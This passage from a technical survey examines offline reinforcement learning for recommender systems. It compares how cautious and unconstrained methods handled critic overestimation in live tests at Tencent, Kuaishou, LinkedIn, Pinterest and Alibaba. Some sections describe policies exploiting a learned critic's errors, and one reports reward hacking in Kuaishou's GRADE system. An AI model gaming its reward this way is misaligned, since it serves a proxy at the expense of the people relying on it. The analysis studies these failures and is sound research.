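*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of the data from those of the algorithm by training several methods on the same logs from simulated robots. Exploratory programs collected data by seeking out unfamiliar situations or a variety of behaviours, ignoring the task's reward. The researchers added rewards to the logs afterwards and trained on them offline. TD3, an actor-critic method with no offline safeguards, usually beat TD3+BC, CQL and a third cautious method. Across four tasks with a simulated walker, TD3 did 106% better on average with exploratory data than with data from a program trained on one of those tasks.

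More exploration was not always better. With a robot arm, purely random movements produced more useful data than any of the purposeful exploration methods, which spent too much time in areas with little reward. On a running task, no log was good enough to train a near-optimal policy.

Tencent's results with unconstrained methods are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, TD3 learned from the mixed exploration data, half of which was random, but its value estimates still grew exponentially and it chose extreme weights. At Tencent News, deep deterministic policy gradient, which also has no offline safeguards, scored 0.7881 offline after training on Gaussian exploration data, close to BatchRL-MTF's 0.7894. One difference is the discount factor, which was 0.95 for TD3 and 0.9 for deep deterministic policy gradient. A constant bias at every step would build up to twice as much at 0.95 as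 at 0.9.

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) make the best-known challenge to the need for constraints. They recorded all of DQN's experience while it learned 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per run, and trained other programs on the recordings alone. On their scale, random play scores 0% and the fully trained DQN scores 100%. Random Ensemble Mixture, the method VPQ later borrowed from, had a median score of 123.8% and beat the original DQN in 49 games, without any constraint to keep it close to the recorded behavior.

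Not every algorithm did well on the same data. DQN, retrained on the recordings, scored 83.4% and beat the original in only 17 games. Replacing its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, raised the score to 111.9%. The recordings also contain every stage from random play to skilled play, including the failed attempts that corrected DQN's overestimates as it learned. Few recommenders have logs like that, since a platform has little reason to serve bad recommendations on such a scale.

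Data that correct one policy's errors may not correct another's. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used Atari games to repeat the test that pairs an active copy of an algorithm with a passive one. The passive copy again generally failed to learn adequately. The two copies' critics gave similar values to the actions the active copy would choose, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million training steps, the copies preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. This supports UnifiedRL's practice of exploring with each newly trained policy, so that the next log includes that policy's own mistakes.

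### Trying unfamiliar actions after deployment

A platform could also let the deployed policy do some of the exploring. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two options. One gives a reward half the time, and the log contains no trials of the other. A sufficiently pessimistic program always picks the familiar option. The paper's program instead maximises its average reward over many plausible values for the unknown option, and it keeps track of the results. It tries the unfamiliar option briefly and keeps it only if it gives more reward. The program loses a little if the option is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

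Their full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of how the environment responds and trains a policy with memory in simulations that each use one of these models. It controls overestimation with long simulations instead of a penalty. After *H* simulated steps, the target is the sum of the simulated rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's own prediction. With a discount of 0.95 and 64 steps, that prediction has a weight of about 4%, so most of the critic's error disappears from the target. The simulation stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, which still limits unfamiliar actions. Stopping earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement, cut the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, because the target again depended heavily on the critic.

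On those datasets NEUBAY nearly matched the best cautious method, which scored 83.6. Its results depended on coverage, and it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets of medium quality and moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. For one hopping robot, adding an uncertainty penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Logs from a well-tuned recommender are probably narrow, so a platform would have to explore before it could safely drop its penalties. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which for a platform means testing them on users.

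The useful amount of optimism may depend on how much conditions have changed since the platform recorded the log. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies that weigh predicted reward against uncertainty differently. In the paper's initial experiments on simulated robots, the most pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the logged one, while the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the physics and the rewards. The full system keeps several policies and chooses among them at every step as live results arrive. On 12 changed tasks, it averaged 77.3, versus 59.4 for a method that learned from scratch with the same amount of live data.

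Users' tastes and the catalogue keep changing, so recommendation may often be closer to the changed tasks. But the system's performance still dropped when live learning began, and on a platform, users would get worse recommendations during such a drop.

### What exploration costs, and why retention makes it slow

Liu and colleagues give no figure for how many users unusual actions drive away. In the content example, spreading users evenly within 0.1 of the current share lowers average retention by about 0.08 percentage points while the exploration lasts. Moving from a share of 0.2 to 0.4 raises retention by one percentage point, so a few rounds of exploration are clearly worthwhile. Once the policy is at 0.4, exploration still lowers retention by the same amount, but there is little left to gain.

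When the outcome curves gently, the average loss per user and the information each user provides about the slope both grow in proportion to the variance of the noise. Halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts the loss per user to a quarter but requires four times as many users to learn the same amount, so the total loss stays the same. The argument for narrow noise is that large deviations may do disproportionate harm, for example by making someone delete the app.

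UnifiedRL can finish a round in a day because its reward is satisfaction within a session. One day of data would include the users who came back quickly but miss many of those who stayed away, so a retention critic trained on it would overestimate most settings. RLUR's cap on rewards reduces the wait. With the 10-hour threshold from the earlier example, the predicted return time is at most 10 hours, so the reward reaches its maximum of 3 within 30 hours of a session's end. By then the reward for the user's next return is known, but for later returns the platform must either wait or rely on bootstrapping.

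Noise is probably a bigger obstacle than delay. Suppose that moving one weight across its explored range changes next-day retention by 0.05 percentage points, roughly the size of the gains Kuaishou reported from replacing whole components. If about 63% of users return the next day, measuring that effect with a standard error half its size takes about 45 million observations. Each exploration group at Tencent News had about 2 million users, so one group would need more than three weeks to collect that many, even if all the observations were independent.

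Drawing new noise for every request, as RLUR does, makes the problem worse. Over a session of 20 requests the noise largely cancels, so users' average weights hardly differ. If retention depends on that average, the platform needs 20 times as much data. It could instead keep each user's noise fixed for days, but then users who drew bad weights would get them every time they opened the app.

Even very large logs may not be enough for such a distant reward. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on difficult simulated tasks with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the paper's analysis experiments point to long horizons as the main cause. Methods that shortened the horizon made much better use of the extra data. A retention critic that covers many future sessions has a far longer horizon than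 UnifiedRL's critics, which cover only the rest of the current session.

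## Fourth view: do without a critic that learns from its own predictions

A retention critic estimates outcomes months ahead by learning from its own predictions. Supporters of a fourth approach do without this. They train on what users later did, or compare several actions with one another, so that no estimate becomes the target for another.

In the content example, dropping bootstrapping would keep the critic's error at a share of 1 from spreading to shares that the logs cover well. The error itself would remain, and an actor that follows the critic's slope would still end up at 1. Even when errors don't compound, a policy that maximises a learned score can still exploit its errors.

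### Reweighting logged sessions

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, needs no critic. It makes each logged action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. An item the platform never showed has no recorded reward, so it can become more probable only by resembling items that earned high rewards.

Because an older policy produced the log, each action also gets an importance weight of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s). YouTube put this method into production in 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* considers this the clearest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result at work in a mature system. Each action was one video from a catalogue of about a million, and the learned policy was one of many sources of candidates for a separate ranking model.

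YouTube shows several videos at once, so its engineers optimised the chance that a video appears among K choices rather than the chance that it comes first. If the choices are independent draws, that chance is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, and each update gains a factor of

K × (1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹.

With K at 10, the factor is about 9.9 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, and about 0.02 for one at 50%. Training stops raising a video's probability once the video is almost certain to appear, which leaves room for other videos.

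YouTube's correction used only the ratio for the current choice, but the rewards that follow also depend on later choices. An exact correction multiplies the ratios for all the remaining steps, and these products vary so much that a few sessions can dominate an update. Over ten choices, the weight is about 58 if the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each choice, and about 0.017 if it is two thirds as likely.

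*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* tests a compromise on a public log of five billion interactions with a music service. The compromise multiplies at most ten ratios and caps the product at 0.5. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for listening to the end. These rewards are summed over the rest of the session with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives offline estimates of the average reward per session.

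| Training method | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| Logged sessions (measured) | 0.5855 |
| Predict the next item | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next item liked or played in full | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, no importance weights | 0.6130 |
| REINFORCE, one ratio | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, up to 10 ratios | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, up to 15 ratios | 0.6295 |

Without importance weights, REINFORCE did worse than imitating the choices users liked. The estimates partly rely on a learned model of users, and the policy has not been tested live.

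The cap of 0.5 applies from the start of training. The new policy begins as a copy of the estimated old policy, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight at 0.5. The program also divides by the sum of the weights, so only their relative size matters. A stretch of a session loses influence once the new policy is less than half as likely as the old one to produce it, but no stretch can gain extra influence because the new policy favours it. This keeps the variance down but introduces a bias toward the logs. Raising the cap to 10 made the policy noticeably worse at retrieving the items users went on to play.

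This method would have more trouble with retention than with likes. All the requests in a session share one return time, so if a holiday brought a user back early, the method would raise the probability of every choice in that session. This noise averages out over enough sessions, but recommendations have such small effects on retention that the method may need a very large number of them.

### Asking for a high return

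A decision transformer treats reinforcement learning as imitation conditioned on return. It represents the log as a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the total reward still to come at each step, and learns to predict each logged action from the state and the return that followed. At deployment, the operator enters a high return and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded such returns in the log.

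The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which the program subtracts the reward received after each action from the target return, then predicts the next action. A target that is too low leads the model to imitate mediocre behaviour, and one that is too high can push it outside its data. The out-of-distribution problem therefore remains, but it now depends on the target the operator chooses.

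*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn successfully replaced a CQL agent with a decision transformer. The agent decided whether to send a notification as a push message, as a badge on the app's icon, or not at all. Repeated training runs of CQL on the same data could produce policies that behaved very differently, and adding features often made training unstable. The decision transformer predicts the range of realistic returns for each user's state, and the team requests a return around the 70th percentile of that range.

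In a week-long test, sessions rose by 0.72% while the number of notifications fell by 1.68%, with no significant change in click rate. In separate tests, requesting a higher percentile for clicks also raised the live click rate. The gain over CQL isn't purely due to dropping the critic, because the transformer also used a richer description of the user, which the team couldn't get CQL to learn from. A basic version with no history and a fixed request accounted for 0.51 percentage points of the gain in sessions.

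A comparison on the video app Kwai's live streams separates the two causes better. *TADT-CSA* (2025) reports that adding a learned summary of the user to an actor-critic method raised total watch time by 10.3%, and that replacing this method with a decision transformer that used the same summary raised it by a further 2.8%. For average watch time, the gains were 12.9% from the summary and 15.3% from the transformer. Both changes therefore helped over the five-day test, and which one helped more depends on the measure.

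The requested return may also have less influence than it appears to. In *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, Wang (2026) trained a decision transformer on film ratings to predict the genre of the next film a user would rate. Raising the requested return for the current choice from the 5th to the 95th percentile changed the predicted share of crime films by 1.8 percentage points. Where the predicted genre matched the one in the log, the average rating rose by only 0.004 stars. Rewriting all 20 returns in the model's input moved the crime share by 23.6 points, but that input describes a history that never happened. On a dataset of anime ratings, neither change had any real effect. These are static tests on logs. LinkedIn's live results are better evidence that a request can steer a policy, but they concern clicks, which respond to a notification much more directly than retention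 does.

There is a simple reason to expect little steering on retention. A model that imitates what came before a good outcome chooses each action in proportion to

how often the logs contain it × how often the good outcome followed.

Suppose setting A makes up 90% of the logs and 60% of its users come back the next day, while setting B makes up 10% and 66% come back. That difference is huge by the standards of live tests, but when the operator conditions the policy on the user coming back, the probability of B rises only from 10% to 10.9%. A system that always takes the most likely action would never use B. Such a policy has little chance to exploit anything, but it also hardly improves on the logged behavior. Returns that add up many rewards, like LinkedIn's, can separate actions more sharply.

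Imitating successful sessions also means copying choices that succeeded by luck. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) points out that most such methods ignore randomness in what follows an action. Mediocre logs are another problem, and *Maximum In-Support Return Modeling for Dynamic Recommendation with Language Model Prior* (Chen, Wang and Yao, 2025) lists them as one of two main challenges for its own decision transformer. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the returns used as labels. The return recorded in one session can be far below what the platform could get from the same situation by combining the best parts of several sessions, so the model rarely learns to combine them.

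Their remedy adds Q-values to the transformer's training. Wang also mentions Q-ALIGN, a newer method that trains the model so that the requested return agrees with the policy's value. These hybrids may well choose better actions, but they bring back the value estimates that decision transformers were meant to avoid.

### Flow networks for retention

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, tried a different objective at Kuaishou. A generative flow network doesn't look for the outcome with the highest reward. It learns to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward, so a session with twice the reward of another should be twice as likely. In the live system, the reward for a session is

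(1 / return time) × exp( α × total immediate reward ),

where the immediate reward is watch time and α sets how much it counts.

To spread this reward over the requests in a session, the method assigns each state a flow F(s), which can be pictured as the amount of water passing through a junction. Training tries to satisfy

F(s) × P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) × P_B(s|s′), with an extra factor for immediate reward.

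P_F comes from the policy and is the probability of moving from s to s′. P_B is a learned estimate of the probability that s′ was reached from s. At the end of the session, the flow must equal the retention reward.

This is still bootstrapping, because each step learns from F(s′), the model's own estimate, much as a critic learns from a Bellman target. Training compares logarithms, so an error of 0.1 in the same direction at each of 20 requests adds up to 2, and the flow at the start of the session is off by a factor of about 7. The flow network does avoid maximising over actions, because its equation uses only the recorded action and the state that followed.

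In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, the method's average return time was 1.50 days, compared with 1.79 for RLUR. The gains in live tests were much smaller. Next-day retention rose by 0.015% when the method replaced fixed fusion weights in an early ranking stage. When it replaced an existing reinforcement-learning system in a later stage, the overall change was 0.002% and not statistically significant, although less active users returned slightly more. Watch time rose in both tests.

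### Comparing groups of weights

Kuaishou's *GRADE* sets fusion weights for searches in the app's marketplace. It has no critic, because it only needs to know which of several weight vectors is better. For each logged search, it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes 20 sets of four weights, which apply to predicted clicks, purchases after a click, orders and sales value.
2. The program re-sorts the logged items with each set and gives each ordering a reward.
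3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the sets with above-average rewards more probable.

*GRADE* also constrains the policy by limiting the size of each update and adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to one trained by ordinary supervised learning.

The reward is a composite:

1.0 × user feedback + 0.3 × model predictions + 0.05 × weight rule.

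The feedback term is high when a ranking puts the items the user clicked or bought near the top. Because purchases are rare, the second term rewards rankings that put items with high predicted clicks and purchases near the top. The third term discourages extreme weights. It subtracts a set fraction of the largest other weight from the weight on orders, then gives a bonus if the result is between 0 and 0.4 and a penalty otherwise. A similar rule applies to the weight on purchases.

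The bonus for orders is at most 0.13 before it is multiplied by 0.05, but even a bonus this small can matter because step 3 rescales every group. The rule makes almost no difference when the user's purchases clearly separate the 20 candidates, but if all 20 put the purchased item in the same position, the predictions and the rule determine which candidates score highest. The rule therefore has the most influence where the user's behaviour provides the least evidence, which is also where a policy could otherwise drift to extreme weights without penalty.

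In a two-week live test against a fixed formula, *GRADE* raised the click rate by 0.6%, the share of clicks that led to purchases by 1.2%, and total orders by 1.6%. A version rewarded only for user feedback raised the click rate more, by 1.04%, but gained about half as much on orders and lowered sales value by 0.46%. The paper calls this reward hacking, and it happened with no critic in the system.

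Kuaishou compared *GRADE* with actor-critic methods only offline, where its lead was small. On ranking purchased items, *GRADE* scored 0.782 and deep deterministic policy gradient scored 0.779. This score is also closely related to *GRADE*'s reward. The live gains are good evidence for the whole system but only weak evidence that removing the critic caused them.

This method is hard to extend to retention. *GRADE* can judge 20 orderings from one log because it assumes the user would have clicked and bought the same items wherever they appeared. We can't use a similar assumption to work out when the user would have come back under the 19 orderings that the platform didn't show. A learned model would have to predict that, and the group comparison would then favour whichever candidate the model overrated. Existing systems that train on freshly generated recommendations have a related limit.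 According to *Session-Level Optimization*, Kuaishou's OneRec in effect learns to agree with its reward model rather than to optimise long-term reward.

### Predicting outcomes that users have already produced

Pinterest keeps a learned predictor but trains it only on observed behaviour. Wang and colleagues label each recommendation with a measure of what the user did later in the session, such as a discounted sum of saves, downloads and screenshots. The ranking model learns to predict this label alongside immediate reactions, and the prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score.

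The label describes what users did under the current recommender, so ranking by it amounts to a single round of policy improvement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this conservative option often works better on narrow logs. In live tests of three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%.

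Another of these rewards initially hurt less active users. Pinterest found that when users enlarge an image for under a second, they are more likely to leave and less likely to save anything. The team trained the ranker to predict these brief views and lowered the score of images likely to cause them. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. A one-second view meant something different for these users, so the team lowered their threshold to half a second, and both trends turned positive.

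The problem here was the choice of what to predict, and only extended measurement on live users revealed it. The predictor itself may even have been accurate, and no error had compounded through bootstrapped targets.

*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains an actor for Alibaba's shopping search against a predictor of long-term value, measured as each user's spending over four days. The actor sets non-negative weights on 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a large purchase, and their weighted sum is a new score for each item. The program averages this score over the items a user saw in a day and adjusts the average to a standard 100 items to get a single number, P. A critic then learns to predict four-day spending from P and the user's features. Its target is the actual spending, with no prediction added.

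For the actor's update, the program freezes the critic and looks for weights that maximise

critic's prediction at 1.05 × P − critic's prediction at P.

The actor is trained to find the score for which a 5% increase seems to raise spending most. A second loss stabilizes training by rewarding P for ranking users in the same order as their spending.

This stops the critic's errors from compounding through its own predictions, but the actor now searches for weights where the critic predicts the steepest slope. Errors in this slope make a critic exploitable, and the search will tend to pick weights for which the critic exaggerates the slope. Confounding could cause such an error. Someone who opens the app to buy a phone sees items with high predicted purchase scores and then spends a lot. Unless the user's features reveal that intention, the critic may credit the scores for the spending. Zhang,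 Dong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the estimate also depends on having enough data at both P and 1.05P.

Their offline results can't settle how serious it is, because the critic that guided the training also produced the scores. The final actor reached a predicted effect of 5.3% more spending for a 5% increase in P, compared with 2.2% for an actor trained simply to maximise predicted spending. *Session-Level Optimization* has the same problem in one experiment, where a model of user feedback chooses the best of several simulated futures and then scores that choice. The score rises with the number of futures, but maximisation bias alone would cause this, and the paper acknowledges that the rise isn't independent evidence of better recommendations.

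The live test is more reassuring, as *DCEO* raised spending by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% over 41 days relative to a standard score based on expected sales value. Alibaba had also limited the damage the actor could do. The actor can only average existing predictions, and its score is one extra term in the old ranking formula, whose other weights stay the same. A more flexible actor that scored items directly was too unstable to train.

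### How long to wait for the outcome

Training on observed outcomes requires choosing how long to observe them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that this choice affects what the actor learns, even when the window is only a few days. The actor put an average of 33% of its weight on predicted clicks when the goal was one-day spending, and 40% when it was four-day spending. They suggest that a longer window favours letting users explore more items.

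Four days is a very short period for measuring retention. RLUR multiplies the weight of each successive session by 0.95, so the first *n* return times carry 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the total weight. Four days of data therefore cover about 19% of what RLUR's critic predicts for a user who opens the app once a day, and about 46% for a user with three sessions a day. Covering 95% takes 59 sessions, or about two months for the once-a-day user. A platform that retrains daily would replace its policy about 60 times in that period.

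Waiting also adds noise, because holidays, news and changes of habit affect each additional return time. Bootstrapping was a way to avoid both problems. A platform that doesn't use it can measure outcomes over a short period accurately, but then needs separate evidence that whatever improves those outcomes also brings users back months later.

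## How much harm overestimation has done in live systems

All four views share the assumption that an exploited critic harms the platform. To measure that harm, a company would have to train two policies on the same logs, one with a safeguard against overestimation and one without, and test both on real users. Few companies have published such a test, partly because they seldom deploy a policy that looks dangerous in training.

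### A policy too risky to launch

Zhang and colleagues trained BatchRL-MTF and competing methods on data from 3.142 million sessions on Tencent's short-video platform. They then tested the policies on users for a month against a Bayesian optimisation baseline. They left TD3 out of this test because it "doesn't work and could seriously hurt user experience". During training, its critic's values had grown exponentially and its actor had produced extreme weights.

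How much harm TD3 would do in a live system is therefore unknown. The closest available evidence comes from UWAC+TD3. This method repeatedly switches off random parts of the critic network, treats the spread of the resulting predictions as uncertainty, and gives uncertain samples less weight in training. It chose unfamiliar fusion weights less often than TD3 did, but Zhang and colleagues still found serious extrapolation error. The table shows the live changes relative to Bayesian optimisation. The evolution strategy in the first row personalises the weights but considers only immediate reactions.

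| Policy | Time in app | Share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | +0.376% | +0.402% |
| UWAC+TD3 | −0.513% | +16.061% |
| CQL | +2.322% | +10.258% |
| BatchRL-MTF | +2.216% | +9.118% |

Users spent less time in the app under UWAC+TD3 than when everyone got the same fusion weights, and about 2.7 percentage points less than under BatchRL-MTF. Yet UWAC+TD3 raised positive interactions, measured as a share of plays, more than any other policy. Most likely, it put too much weight on predicted likes and shares, so the feed filled with videos that draw a quick reaction but don't hold people for long. The share could also have risen because users played fewer videos, but plays would have had to fall by about 14% to account for the whole rise, which seems unlikely when time in the app fell by only 0.5%.

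The reward doesn't seem to be the cause. When Zhang and colleagues retrained BatchRL-MTF with a higher reward for interactions, the share of plays with an interaction rose by 9.651%, still far short of 16%, and time in the app rose by 2.550%. Whether UWAC+TD3 did harm overall depends on how many minutes in the app a like is worth. Zhang and colleagues based their reward weights on how each behaviour relates to later time in the app, and by that standard UWAC+TD3 did harm overall.

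Zhang and colleagues say that BatchRL-MTF's own critic still overestimates unfamiliar weights, and that extrapolation error increased when they let the actor shift weights by more than 0.15. The system achieved its live gains with this faulty critic, but the actor couldn't choose the weights where the critic's errors were worst.

### An unconstrained policy that worked

At Tencent News, Liu and colleagues tested an unconstrained method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on live users for a week alongside several cautious methods. The baseline was an evolution strategy. "Valid consumption" is the number of videos per day that a user watches for more than 10 seconds. IntegratedRL-MTF, in the last row, is the original name of UnifiedRL.

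| Policy | Watching time | Valid consumption |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | +0.81% | +1.39% |
| CQL | +0.95% | +1.62% |
| BatchRL-MTF | +0.98% | +1.79% |
| IQL | +1.15% | +2.09% |
| IntegratedRL-MTF | +1.74% | +4.64% |

The first four policies learned from the same log of about 6.8 million sessions, so the differences between them come from the algorithms. DDPG achieved roughly two thirds of IQL's gain on both measures. Going without a safeguard reduced the gain in valid consumption by at most 0.70 percentage points and the gain in watching time by at most 0.34. By these measures, users were still better off than under the old system. IntegratedRL-MTF's much larger lead is not a fair measure of the harm, because its training data also came from a different exploration scheme.

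Other design choices mattered more on this platform. Liu and colleagues gave the actor in their later enhanced-state system information about each video as well as the user, and had it output separate fusion weights for each video. Valid consumption was 3.84% higher than with IntegratedRL-MTF, a difference more than five times the gap between DDPG and IQL.

### Why the two Tencent studies disagree

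The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they relied on different evidence. Zhang and colleagues judged TD3 by its training curves rather than users' reactions, and Liu and colleagues reported users' reactions to DDPG but no training curves. DDPG's critic may also have been far too optimistic despite its live gains, since an error that is equal for all actions does no harm. However, TD3's actor went to extreme weights, and DDPG's actor probably did not, given those gains.

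This is more puzzling because the method that failed was TD3, which takes the lower of two critics' predictions to reduce overestimation, a precaution that standard DDPG lacks.

Several other differences can't explain much:

- **Baseline:** Tencent News probably had the harder one to beat, since the evolution strategy did slightly better than Bayesian optimisation in Zhang and colleagues' test.
- **Reward:** both teams define it in nearly the same way.
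- **Length of training:** both papers give 300,000 training epochs with batches of 256 for their own systems.

The harm might depend on the range of possible actions. Both teams rescale their weights to run from −1 to 1, but neither gives the original ranges. If Tencent News's original range was narrower, even its most extreme weights may have been fairly harmless.

The difference in exploration data is a stronger candidate explanation. DDPG learned entirely from small changes to a working policy, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half of TD3's data came from random weights, which left it with about 1.4 million training sessions near a working policy, against DDPG's 6.8 million. TD3's critic therefore had much less evidence about small improvements, and its random samples were spread thinly over 12 dimensions. The random weights should have helped in one way, because they cover more of the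 range, and unconstrained methods did well on varied data in Yarats and colleagues' simulated tasks.

The difference in discount factors, 0.95 for TD3 and 0.9 for DDPG, makes little difference to the accumulated bias in Zhang and colleagues' data, where sessions averaged about 3.6 steps. Over four steps, a constant bias of *b* per step adds up to 3.7*b* at 0.95 and 3.4*b* at 0.9. The total at 0.95 is double the total at 0.9 only over long sequences.

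However, exponential growth suggests that TD3's errors were multiplying. Suppose the critic magnifies an error by 8% each time it learns from its own prediction, before discounting. The error then changes by a factor of

1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026 at the higher discount, and 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972 at the lower one.

The first grows without limit and the second shrinks toward zero. Any magnification between about 5% and 11% would have the same result. Short sessions don't necessarily prevent this, because TD3's state describes the user's last 500 videos and so barely changes from one request to the next. An update that raises the estimate for one request therefore probably also raises the estimate used as its target.

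The discount explains the shape of TD3's curve better than the exploration data do, but neither paper tests either explanation. The results could also be due to chance, since offline training can produce very different policies from one run to the next. Retraining DDPG on the Tencent News log with a discount of 0.95 and no other changes would be an easy way to test the discount's effect.

### Months of retention data from Kuaishou

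Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public dataset of short-video sessions. Separate parts of the simulator predict how a user reacts to videos, when the user leaves, and on which of the next ten days the user returns. The cross-entropy method in the first row is a search procedure that platforms commonly use to set ranking weights. The two "return time only" versions of RLUR have the retention critic but none of the additions, such as the critic for immediate feedback.

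| Method | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| RLUR, return time only, discount 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| RLUR, return time only, discount 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

TD3 did acceptably in the simulator, slightly better than the cross-entropy method, but Cai and colleagues left it out of the live test because its training was unstable. They attribute the instability to the long wait for return times, which the simulator doesn't reproduce because simulated users return without any real delay. The results are also averages over the last 50 episodes of training, which suggests that the policies acted in the simulator as they learned and could correct their mistakes. A method can therefore do well in the simulator and still be unsafe to train on real logs.

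The discount could also explain TD3's trouble at Kuaishou. RLUR's retention critic uses a discount of 1 within a session, and if TD3 did too, its errors would have faded even less than at Tencent. The unconstrained method that worked had the lowest discount of the three, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

For the live test, Cai and colleagues split users at random between RLUR and the cross-entropy method and followed them for more than 100 days. By then, RLUR's lead was:

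- 0.450% in how often users opened the app
- 0.2% in daily active users
- 0.053% in next-day retention
- 0.063% in retention on the seventh day.

Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.01% in retention statistically significant on platforms of this size. Daily users and retention rose slowly until day 80 and then sharply until day 100. They don't explain the jump, and a one-month test would have ended before it.

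These gains are good evidence that a system with a bootstrapped retention critic can bring users back more often, but they show little about how much harm overestimation did, because no group of users received a version without safeguards. A system with a partly exploited critic could still beat the cross-entropy method while losing much of the gain that an accurate critic would bring. Comparing RLUR's predicted return times with the actual ones would help show whether this happened, but Cai and colleagues publish no such comparison.

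### A matched test at LinkedIn

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a LinkedIn system that decides whether to send each notification. The system's reward is the sum of site visits and predicted clicks, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The log covered one week of decisions for a small share of users, made by an existing policy that sometimes acted at random.

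The team trained Double DQN, a two-network form of Q-learning from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, with and without CQL's penalty. In tests on users, they compared both versions with LinkedIn's existing system, which relied on supervised predictions.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Sessions | no significant change | +0.24% |
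| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

A weekly active user is someone who visits at least once in a given week, so this measure is close to retention. The two versions differ by 0.87 percentage points on it, which is a large effect because the percentages cover the whole site, including people who would have visited without a notification.

The results also help to distinguish a bad policy from a bad reward. Without the penalty, LinkedIn sent 7.72% more notifications at a 7.79% lower click rate, or roughly 0.7% fewer clicks, and sessions did not change detectably. The policy therefore incurred more deductions for sending notifications with no measurable gain to offset them, so it probably did worse than the old system on the reward it had learned to maximise. Following overestimates would have this effect, whereas a policy that successfully maximised a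 badly chosen reward would have scored well on it.

Prabhakar and colleagues blame overestimation in general terms, but they report no critic values that would confirm it. The clicks in the reward were a model's predictions, so the policy may have exploited that model as well as the critic, or instead of it. The harm occurred even though the system had only two actions and the random decisions put some examples of both in the log. The log probably lacked users who had already received far more notifications than the old policy would send.

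An earlier LinkedIn test had the opposite result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) used Double DQN, without a penalty, to time non-urgent notifications, and rewarded it only for visits. In a week-long test, sessions rose by 0.30% even though the system sent 3.49% fewer notifications, and users turned off notifications of a given type 4.37% less often.

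Their simulations suggest how the same method could succeed once and fail once. Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on one simulated log, changing only settings such as the learning rate and network size. Only 38 beat the policy that had produced the log. In Prabhakar and colleagues' offline comparison, policies trained with CQL's penalty varied less from run to run than policies trained without it. A method without a guard against overestimation may thus produce a good policy some of the time, and its live result depends on whether the team picks a good one. Both LinkedIn teams chose their candidates by offline evaluation, but with different estimators.

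### What companies leave out

Every live result here comes from the company that runs the platform, usually in a paper presenting its own new system. The methods without safeguards against overestimation are the baselines in these papers, and a team has little reason to tune a baseline carefully. The results could therefore overstate the harm of omitting safeguards.

Published results can also understate the harm, because companies seldom publish failed launches. Tencent's short-video team and Kuaishou's both withheld TD3 from users because of how it behaved in training, so the policies most likely to do damage have no live results. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube's best-known system, but that system learns without a critic, so its results can't show how much harm a critic's overestimation does.

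Most of the tests also measure something other than retention. Tencent's two studies report viewing and interactions, one over a month and the other over a week. Both measures could improve while a policy slowly drives people away. If an exploited retention critic did this kind of harm, a short test would catch only the beginning. Of these tests, only Kuaishou's followed retention for months, and it included no unguarded policy. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their test covered only a week, and cite the cost of measuring engagement over a period as long as a year.

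## Whether caution favours what is already popular

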